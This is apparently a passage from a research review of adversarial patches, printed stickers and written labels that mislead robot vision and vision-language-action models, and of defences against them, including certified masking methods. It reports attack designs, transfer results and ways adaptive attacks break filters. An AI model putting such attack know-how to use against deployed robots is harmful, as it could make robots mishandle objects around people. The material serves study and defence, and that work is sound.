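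These controls help interpret the printed test by Wang and colleagues. In the worst case above, a random patch reduced FastWAM's successes by about a third. The same proportional loss would have lowered success on the bottle task from 72% to about 47%, but it fell to 12%. The optimised pattern therefore probably caused most of the drop, although the controls were run in simulation and the printed test on a real table. A printed control would have been easy to add.

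### Other models, including commercial ones

Lu and colleagues designed their patch to also work on other models by changing the early visual features that different models tend to share. The patch, computed on OpenVLA, cut the success rate of a closely related model from 98.25% to 5.75%. On π0, which has a different design and training data, the success rate fell only from 92% to 86%.

Liu and colleagues' best patch was much more effective against π0, which completed 24.25% of tasks. But they put the patch under the object, where even a random pattern lowered success to 76.25%, whereas Lu and colleagues kept theirs clear of the objects. The two attacks therefore differ in placement as well as in the quality of the pattern.

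Patches that make a robot do a chosen task seem to transfer less well than patches that only make it fail. When Ye and colleagues tried their patches on another version of the same model, at most 12% of attempts succeeded. Paraphrasing the instruction also reduced the patches' success on one model, from 72.8% to 19.6%.

In their tables, Lu and colleagues use the column heading "physical" for patches that were computed on a model trained with recordings of real robots and then tested in simulation, not for printed patches. Han and colleagues use the heading in the same way.

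These tests used only research or openly available vision-language-action and world action models, so they don't show how a closed model in a commercial robot would respond. The road-sign attacks tested on commercial vehicles mostly failed, so these results may not carry over to commercial robots.

A closed model isn't necessarily safe either, because Han and colleagues' black-box attack needs only the movements that the model outputs. By default, though, the attack uses 2,048 queries in each of 100 rounds, or 204,800 queries. An attacker who can send pictures directly to the model might manage that many, but not one who can only hold pictures up in front of a robot.

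### Cameras that move with the arm

The printed patches on the stand and the wall faced cameras that stayed still or nearly still. Many robot arms also carry a camera on the wrist, which turns and approaches the object as the arm moves. A flat patch can end up nearly edge-on to this camera or outside its view.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, put the pattern on a solid object instead. They attacked a small network that guides a gripper towards a can of tomato soup using only a wrist camera. The network takes no written instructions, so it isn't a vision-language-action model. The adversarial object was a mustard bottle with a computed pattern over its whole surface. For comparison, they optimised a flat pattern the same way on the top of a thin slab. The table shows the share of simulated trials in which the gripper went to the adversarial object instead of the can,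 for some of the viewing angles they tested.

| Viewing angle | Flat patch | Solid object |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73% | 78% |
| 30–40° | 46.4% | 64% |
| 60–70° | 15% | 40% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% |

From straight on, the two worked about equally well. The solid object also became less effective at steep angles, but far more slowly.

The objective mattered even more than the shape. When Lee and colleagues optimised the pattern only to disturb the gripper's movements, the gripper missed the can in 15.2% of trials, because the network recovered as soon as the object left the camera's view. When they optimised it to draw the gripper towards the adversarial object, which also kept the object in view, the gripper missed the can in 81.8% of trials.

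The distance to the object also keeps changing, so the program started with distant views to set the coarse shapes, then gradually moved to closer ones for the fine detail. This order drew the gripper to the object in 80.4% of trials, compared with 73.7% when the program mixed all distances from the start.

The team then made patterned cubes and cylinders and tested each shape with a real robot in two settings, running 30 trials per setting. In 15 to 22 of each set of 30 trials, the gripper came within 10 centimetres of the adversarial object and closer to it than to the real target. They report no trials with a plain cube or cylinder, so we can't tell how often the gripper would have gone to an unfamiliar object without the pattern.

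Flat patches can work against robots with wrist cameras. The simulated robots in Liu and colleagues' tests had both a wrist camera and a fixed camera, and a patch lying beneath an object still worked. As a gripper comes down from above, its camera probably views such a patch nearly face-on.

None of these patterns sits on the object that the robot is supposed to handle, so none is a sticker. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites an attack that does put the pattern on the object. This attack, Tex3D, computes a pattern for the object's surface and made robot models fail in up to 96.7% of cases. Such a pattern still has far more space than a label on a bottle.

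### Stickers with words on them

The simplest adversarial sticker is a handwritten label, which can be made without computing gradients. In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that when such a label was stuck to an object, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classified the object as whatever was written on it.

CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. It learned to do this from 400 million captioned pictures, and in the process learned to respond to writing inside pictures. The word "cup" on a detergent bottle can therefore move the picture's numbers closer to those for the phrase "a photo of a cup". The iCub's network learned from photographs with labels rather than captions, so a written word probably wouldn't affect it this way.

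Iranmanesh and Liu summarise two larger measurements. In SCAM, a collection of photographs with handwritten labels, the labels lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from under 3 points to more than 66. CHAI, an attack that places signs in front of drones and ground vehicles controlled by models that interpret both pictures and text, succeeded in more than 87% of tests with real vehicles. Its designers optimised the signs' wording, colours and position, so a handwritten sticky note shouldn't be expected to work as often. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines attacks in which text in the scene slows a robot down by making its model reason for too long.

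Iranmanesh and Liu tested plain printed words on a simulated household robot that fetches objects. The robot's own detector doesn't respond to writing, so they added CLIP to make the final choice of object, as it does in some other robots. CLIP scores how well each object matches the instruction, and the robot accepts the best match if it scores at least 0.28. Ordinary wrong objects scored 0.17 to 0.25, and the right ones scored 0.28 to 0.30.

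In each trial, the researchers put a sticker with the name of the requested object on a surface along the robot's route, closer to its starting point than the real object. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials. In 37 of those, it picked up the sticker. In the other three, it picked up a knife that happened to be in front of the sticker, because the word was visible in the background of the cropped image.

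The 59 trials are a small and favourable selection. Out of 1,199 tasks without an attack, the robot completed only 10 and reached the last step in another 49. The researchers used only these 59. They report no trials with a blank sticker, though the scores of ordinary objects suggest that one would rarely have passed the threshold.

The robot stores each accepted object in a map of the room and doesn't check the entry again. In several trials it saw the sticker, kept exploring for a few seconds, and then came back to pick it up only because of the map entry.

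## Defences and what they guarantee

The simplest defence against a sticker is to let the robot leave an object unlabelled. Other defences filter the image, retrain the network or blank out parts of the image. Some defences that blank out parts of the image have a proven guarantee.

### Refusing to answer

The iCub normally reports whichever object has the highest score, even when every score is low. Melis and colleagues changed the robot to give a label only if the highest score is above zero. Otherwise it treats the picture as an adversarial example or a new object, and can ask its human teacher for the right label.

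The rule would work badly with linear classifiers, whose scores can keep growing however far a picture is from anything the robot has seen. With the cup weights of 1 and −1 from the earlier example, features of 100 and 0 give a cup score of 100, though no real cup in that example has features like these. Melis and colleagues therefore use the RBF classifier, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training pictures. Suppose the cup classifier has stored a single cup and computes

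score = exp(−distance²) − 0.5

A picture with the same features as the stored cup scores 0.5. The score is −0.13 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly −0.5 at a distance of 3. A picture far from every object's training examples has only negative scores, so the robot does not label it. Melis and colleagues call these pictures blind-spot examples.

The rule can't detect a picture whose features match those of another object. If a picture of a stickered detergent bottle has the same features as the stored cup, the cup score is 0.5 and the robot reports a cup.

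In most tests, the RBF classifier lost accuracy more slowly with this rule than without it. With the rule, its accuracy even rose at first as the attack grew stronger. Melis and colleagues suggest that very small changes immediately push pictures into blind spots, where the robot refuses to classify them. This implies that the curves count refusing an altered picture as a correct answer. If so, a picture that the robot would have refused anyway counts as an error when unaltered and as a success after an invisible change, so part of the rise may come from the scoring.

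A stricter threshold, set so that each object's classifier missed 5% more of its own unaltered pictures, improved the curves significantly. But in a recording session of 220 pictures, that means 11 more missed pictures. For each of these, the robot would ask an unnecessary question or, if another object still had a positive score, give a wrong label.

All these curves come from full-image attacks, and Melis and colleagues don't report whether the robot would have rejected the picture with the simulated sticker. The sticker's strong local change might produce features unlike those of any training picture. It might instead produce features close to those of a cup, because the attack program keeps running after the label has changed.

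An attacker who knew about the rule could also adjust the attack. The iCub program widens the gap between two scores, so it could end with −0.2 for cup and −1.5 for detergent. The robot would refuse that result because neither score is above zero. The attacker could avoid this by raising the cup score itself until it passed zero.

*Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) measured how well networks detect unfamiliar objects under patch attacks. With adversarial training, one of the study's baselines, a network labelled 87.48% of known objects correctly on the very small pictures of CIFAR-10. It scored 76.35 at telling known objects from unknown ones, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect system scores 100. On TinyImageNet, which has many more kinds of object, the figures were 60.25% and 64.46. A robot that scored 64.46 would often reject familiar objects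 or accept unfamiliar ones.

### Filtering out the sticker

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, tried to weaken a patch before the picture reaches the classifier. Their filter relies on the fact that the colours in computed patches usually change abruptly from one pixel to the next. For each pixel, the filter measures how sharply the picture changes across and down, and combines the two into a number *g*, scaled to run from 0 to 1 over the picture. It then divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and leaves alone any block where *g* averages 0.1 or less. In the other blocks, it multiplies each pixel value by

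1 − 2.3 × *g*

or by zero if this is negative. A pixel with a value of 200 and a *g* of 0.3 drops to 62. If *g* is 0.44 or more, the pixel turns black.

Naseer and colleagues tested the filter with Inception v3 on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. LaVAN patches covering 2% of the picture lowered accuracy from 75.61% to 11.00%, and the filter brought it back to 70.90%. On pictures without a patch, the filter lowered accuracy to 71.05%. It could lower accuracy more on product labels, which are full of small print and sharp edges.

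They also tried an attack that accounted for the filter by running each picture through it, but ignored the filter when computing the gradient. This attack succeeded in only 18% of cases, compared with 88% without a defence. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) computed the gradient through the filter as well, and the defence failed.

They also broke digital watermarking, a defence that finds the areas the label is most sensitive to and blanks them out. The table shows how many ImageNet pictures each defended classifier still labelled correctly. The patches were always in a corner.

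| Patch, in pixels | Smoothing, attack ignores it | Smoothing, attack includes it | Watermarking, attack ignores it | Watermarking, attack includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The two groups' results for smoothing differ less than they appear to, because Naseer and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced one randomly chosen wrong label, while Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label. Even so, a defence that leaves accuracy at 14% does not protect the classifier.

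Naseer and colleagues found that with the watermarking defence, Inception v3 was 67.70% accurate on pictures with a patch covering 2% of the image, but only 52.77% accurate on pictures without a patch. Accuracy is lower without a patch because the defence then blanks out part of the real object.

### Training on adversarial rectangles

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained networks to withstand patches. Their program slides a grey rectangle over each training picture to find where it disturbs the classifier most, then computes an adversarial pattern to fill the rectangle there. The network learns to label these altered pictures correctly. A faster version of the search tries only a few positions where the gradient is large.

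For road signs, the rectangle measured 7 by 7 pixels in a 32 by 32 picture, about 5% of the area. Wu and colleagues attacked the network with simulated versions of Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers, and counted any wrong label as a successful attack. The network still labelled over 90% of the stop signs correctly, or about 85% when trained with the faster search. Networks trained against faint full-image changes labelled fewer than 50% correctly when the attack was strong. Without an attack, the new training lowered accuracy on all signs from 98.69% to about 95%.

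The training helped against both the stop-sign stickers and the eyeglass frames, neither of which is shaped like the training rectangle, so the protection extends to other shapes. On faces, it held up well even when a patch covered 20% of the picture, about twice the area of the training rectangle.

The stop-sign test used only 40 signs, so each sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points. All the stickers were digital. Wu and colleagues argue that printed ones would be no more effective, because a printed pattern also has to work from different angles and in different light. That is reasonable for the pattern, but the same changes make the sign itself harder to recognise. The results also don't rule out that a better attack would succeed, as happened with the filters.

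A robot like the iCub couldn't learn this protection on its own, because it only updates its last stage.

### Proving that no patch can change the label

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a stated size and shape can change the classifier's label for a particular test picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and with such a proof.

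After breaking the two filters, Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence against patches. Their program lets every pixel under the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and calculates the range of values each score could take. Suppose the detergent score exceeds the cup score by 1 + 0.5*a* − 0.8*b*, where *a* and *b* are the covered pixels. The smallest possible difference is 0.2, when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so no patch in that position can make the robot report a cup. The program repeats the calculation for every position and every other label. Training a large network this way takes too much computation, so the method works only with small networks and small pictures.

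*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence that works with any classifier. The defender puts blank squares, called masks, over the picture and checks whether the label changes. These masks are unrelated to the attacker's mask, which is the map of pixels the attacker can change. The defender has to assume a maximum patch size and choose the masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

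Suppose a picture is a single row of 12 pixels and a sticker covers two neighbouring pixels. Four masks are enough. Mask A covers pixels 1–4, B covers 4–7, C covers 7–10 and D covers 9–12. Because neighbouring masks overlap, at least one mask covers the whole sticker wherever it is placed.

Suppose the sticker covers pixels 5 and 6 of a picture of detergent, and only mask B hides it. In the first round, the program applies each mask by itself. The classifier outputs "cup" under A and D, "detergent" under B and "sponge" under C. If all four labels were the same, the program would return that label and stop. Because they differ, it sets aside the most common label, "cup", and runs a second round for each mask that gave a different one. In that round, it keeps the mask in place and adds every mask in turn.

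| First mask | Adding A | Adding B | Adding C | Adding D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ("detergent") | detergent | detergent | detergent | detergent | accept |
| C ("sponge") | sponge | detergent | sponge | cup | discard |

All the labels for B agree, so the program returns "detergent", even though three of the four labels in the first round were wrong. If neither B nor C had passed, it would have returned "cup".

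The guarantee holds for every picture that meets one condition: without a sticker, the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Now put any sticker of the assumed size anywhere on that picture. Some mask, which we can call M, hides it completely. Under M, the picture with the sticker is identical to the picture without it, and it stays identical when the program adds another mask. So every prediction that includes M is correct. The program has only three ways to return a label:

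- All the labels in the first round agree. M's label is one of them and is correct, so they are all correct.
- A label that differs from the majority passes the second round. If it were wrong, adding M would have produced the correct label, and the labels would not have agreed.
- No such label passes, and the program returns the majority label. If the majority were wrong, M's correct label would have differed from it. It would also have passed the second round, because every pair that includes M is correct, and the program would already have returned it.

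This argument holds whatever is printed on the sticker, so it also covers an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. A simple vote after the first round would not give this guarantee, because the attacker may control every prediction made from an image where the sticker is still visible.

### What the guarantee costs

In a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, a square patch covering 2% of the area is 32 pixels wide. Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide according to their formula for this patch size. With a vision transformer, the defended classifier labelled 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defence, and its certified accuracy was 62.1%. PatchGuard, an earlier certified defence from the same group, labelled 54.6% of clean pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 26.0%.

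In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, the defended classifier's measured accuracy fell to 77.2% under one attack and to 69.9% under a longer attack that tried ten patch positions. No attack with a patch of that size can reduce accuracy on those pictures below the certified accuracy of 63.6%.

The defence is slow because the classifier has to label many versions of each picture. It took 672 milliseconds per picture on one graphics processor, compared with 17 for the undefended transformer. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

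The guarantee also varies with the object. Certified accuracy was generally higher for objects that filled more of the picture, because a mask can hide a small object entirely. It was 100% for some categories, such as hamsters, and 4% for screens. We can therefore infer little about a particular bottle from an average over ImageNet.

### CertMask and MRCert

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a single round of masks, arranged so that a fixed number of them, *k*, cover any possible patch. The classifier labels each masked image. If all the labels agree, the program returns that label. If not, but some label appears exactly *k* times, it returns that one. Otherwise it returns the most common label. For a patch covering 2% of the image, the researchers report a certified accuracy of 75.5%, which is 13.4 percentage points above PatchCleanser.

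But covering the sticker doesn't guarantee the correct label under this voting rule. Suppose there are 12 masks and two of them cover the sticker. Those two give "detergent", and in the worst case the attacker controls the labels from the other ten. If all ten give "cup", "detergent" appears exactly twice and the program returns it. If the attacker's pattern makes one of the ten give "detergent", that label appears three times and "cup" nine times. No label appears exactly twice, so the program returns "cup".

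Unless the program makes some further check, the 75.5% isn't a guarantee in the sense that PatchCleanser's 62.1% is. It may mostly reflect how often the classifier is right under one mask, which is easier than being right under two.

The claimed gain in speed is also doubtful. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, their test with a 2% patch needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser starts with 36 masks and often stops there on clean pictures. It needs at most 666 different predictions, 36 with one mask and 630 with two.

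*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is measured on clean test pictures with known labels, but a working robot doesn't know the label, and the sticker may already be in view. *MRCert* proves that earlier mask-based methods can never certify a picture whose label an attack has changed, because the mask that hides the sticker restores the original label, so the masked labels can't all match the label of the unmasked picture.

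MRCert uses up to four masks at once and certifies an incoming picture if no single further patch could change its answer. A picture with a sticker differs from its clean version only in the area under the sticker, so replacing the sticker with what lies beneath it counts as one such patch. If the picture is certified, its clean version must therefore get the same answer. The guarantee assumes that the picture contains at most one patch of the stated size. It does not prevent ordinary mistakes, so a robot that would mislabel the clean bottle could give a certified wrong answer.

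Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. The table lists the ImageNet results for all four defences, each using a vision transformer. The base networks differ, so small gaps in the results are weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

| Defence | Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
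| PatchCleanser | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | 1% | 84.1% | 77.6% |
| CertMask | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCURE | 0.5% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| PatchCURE | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 0.5% | 81.3% | 57.8% |
| MRCert | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |

MRCert certifies fewer clean pictures because its condition is stricter, but it has an advantage on pictures that have already been attacked. Zhou and colleagues put 2% patches on 500 ImageNet pictures, and the undefended classifier got every one wrong. PatchCURE returned the correct label for 62.2% of them but could certify none. MRCert returned the correct label for 49.0% and certified 24.8%. A robot could use those certificates to identify which answers to rely on.

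### Traffic signs

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that PatchCleanser can fail almost completely when one small area decides the label. They used 2,000 test pictures from a German collection with 43 kinds of sign, and a square patch covering 2.4% of the picture. Their larger network took pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, the same size as the iCub's crop. In these pictures, the patch was 20 pixels wide and each mask was 38 pixels wide.

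With ordinary training, the defence certified 1.7% of the pictures for a small network and 4.8% for ResNet-50. These rates are low because a mask can cover the part of a sign that identifies it. For example, speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when a mask covers the digits. The small network's error rate was about 3% with a mask at the edge of the picture, but 50% to 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. The defence certified none of the 651 speed limit signs for this network.

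Saxena and colleagues retrained both networks on pictures covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks. For half the pairs, they drew one mask from the central part of the picture. They did not change the defence itself, so the proof still applies. The last two columns show accuracy under an actual patch attack.

| Network | Training | Clean, with defence | Certified | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence |
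|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network | With masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy even under attack, because the networks misclassified so many of the masked pictures. After the new training, the defence helped both networks.

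The certified figures hold for any pattern on a patch of this size. The figures under attack are weaker evidence, because the attacker targeted the undefended network. All the patches were digital, each network was trained only once, and checking a picture took all 666 predictions. Saxena and colleagues don't say how many speed limit signs the retrained networks could certify. Where the masks hide every digit, a network can't tell a 30 from an 80, however much it is trained.

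The same problem could arise with household objects. If two detergent bottles have the same shape, only the label distinguishes them, and a mask large enough to cover a sticker may also cover the brand name. A robot that only has to tell detergent from cups could still rely on shape.

### Certified sizes and real stickers

A 2% square in the iCub's 128-pixel crop is about 18 pixels wide. If a bottle 25 centimetres tall fills the height of the crop, the square matches a sticker about 3.5 centimetres wide, slightly larger than a postage stamp. A label of 10 by 8 centimetres on the same bottle would cover about 51 by 41 pixels, or 13% of the crop. Moving the bottle away from the camera doesn't reduce the label's share much, because the crop shrinks with the bottle.

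A defender can assume a larger patch, but the larger masks this requires hide more of the object. Xiang and colleagues report a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 46.1% for a square covering 8% of the picture and 20.5% for one covering 25%. A square large enough to contain the label in this example would cover about 16%, so its certified accuracy would fall between those two figures. The eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of the face image, and the toaster patch had to cover about 10% of the picture to work reliably, so most of the well-known attacks are also larger than the sizes researchers usually certify.

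The guarantee also depends on the sticker's shape. A long, thin strip can have the same area as a square covering 1% of the picture but not fit inside any of the masks made for that square. When Xiang and colleagues chose masks to cover every rectangle with 1% of the picture's area, certified accuracy on 500 pictures fell from 68.2% to 49.8%.

An attacker can also use several stickers, as Eykholt and colleagues did on the stop sign. A guarantee for one patch covers two stickers only if both fit inside one patch of the assumed size. To cover two separate patches, the classifier must label the picture correctly under every combination of four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two squares each covering 1% of the picture, compared with 63.2% for one square covering 2%. For two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE and a rival defence could not certify any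 pictures.

A defence can cover larger stickers by guaranteeing less. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, prove only that the correct label stays among the classifier's top few guesses. They reach a certified accuracy of up to 57.3% on this weaker guarantee for a patch 96 pixels wide, which covers about 18% of a 224-pixel-wide square picture. A robot could use such a shortlist if it had another way to choose from it, such as weighing the object.

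The proofs also hold only if every pixel outside the patch stays the same. A glossy sticker can throw a reflection onto the bottle, and a large bright one can make the camera darken the whole picture. These effects are probably small, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover robots that turn camera images directly into movements, because the proofs apply only to classifiers that return a label.

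### Looking again, using another sensor or asking

A robot can also gather more information if an alarm prompts it to. Minority Reports, an older defence that Xiang and colleagues tested for comparison, raises an alarm when its masked predictions disagree, and doesn't try to recover the label. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, its certified accuracy reached 74.3%, but this fell to about 60%, no better than PatchCleanser's, when the two defences had matching clean accuracy.

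Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can set off the alarm every time and leave the system without an answer. This is a serious problem for a driverless car, but a robot holding a bottle can usually stop safely and turn the bottle round.

None of the studies discussed here measured how often a second look corrects a sticker attack. In earlier tests, the classifier misidentified the stickered coffee mug in all 14 photographs, taken from up to 15 degrees to the side, so a small change of angle may not be enough. Turning the sticker out of sight should work better, unless the attacker has put one on each side.

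Conflicting labels from two views would also be hard to interpret. The iCub labels 70.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, so if the errors in the two views were independent, both labels would be right only 49% of the time, and the views would often conflict with no sticker present. Comparing views would work better for a robot that only had to recognise broad kinds of object.

There is even less evidence on other sensors. None of these studies tested a scale or a barcode reader against a stickered object.

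Asking a person is the only one of these options that Melis and colleagues built into their defence. A person can still recognise a bottle with a sticker on it, so the answer should usually be right. The researchers didn't test how often the robot would ask or how people would respond, and they warn that a malicious teacher could deliberately give the robot wrong labels.

If the stickered bottle has the same features as a cup, storing it as an example of detergent could make the robot worse at recognising real cups, even if the teacher answered honestly. It would be safer to use the teacher's answer for the current task and leave that picture out of the training set.
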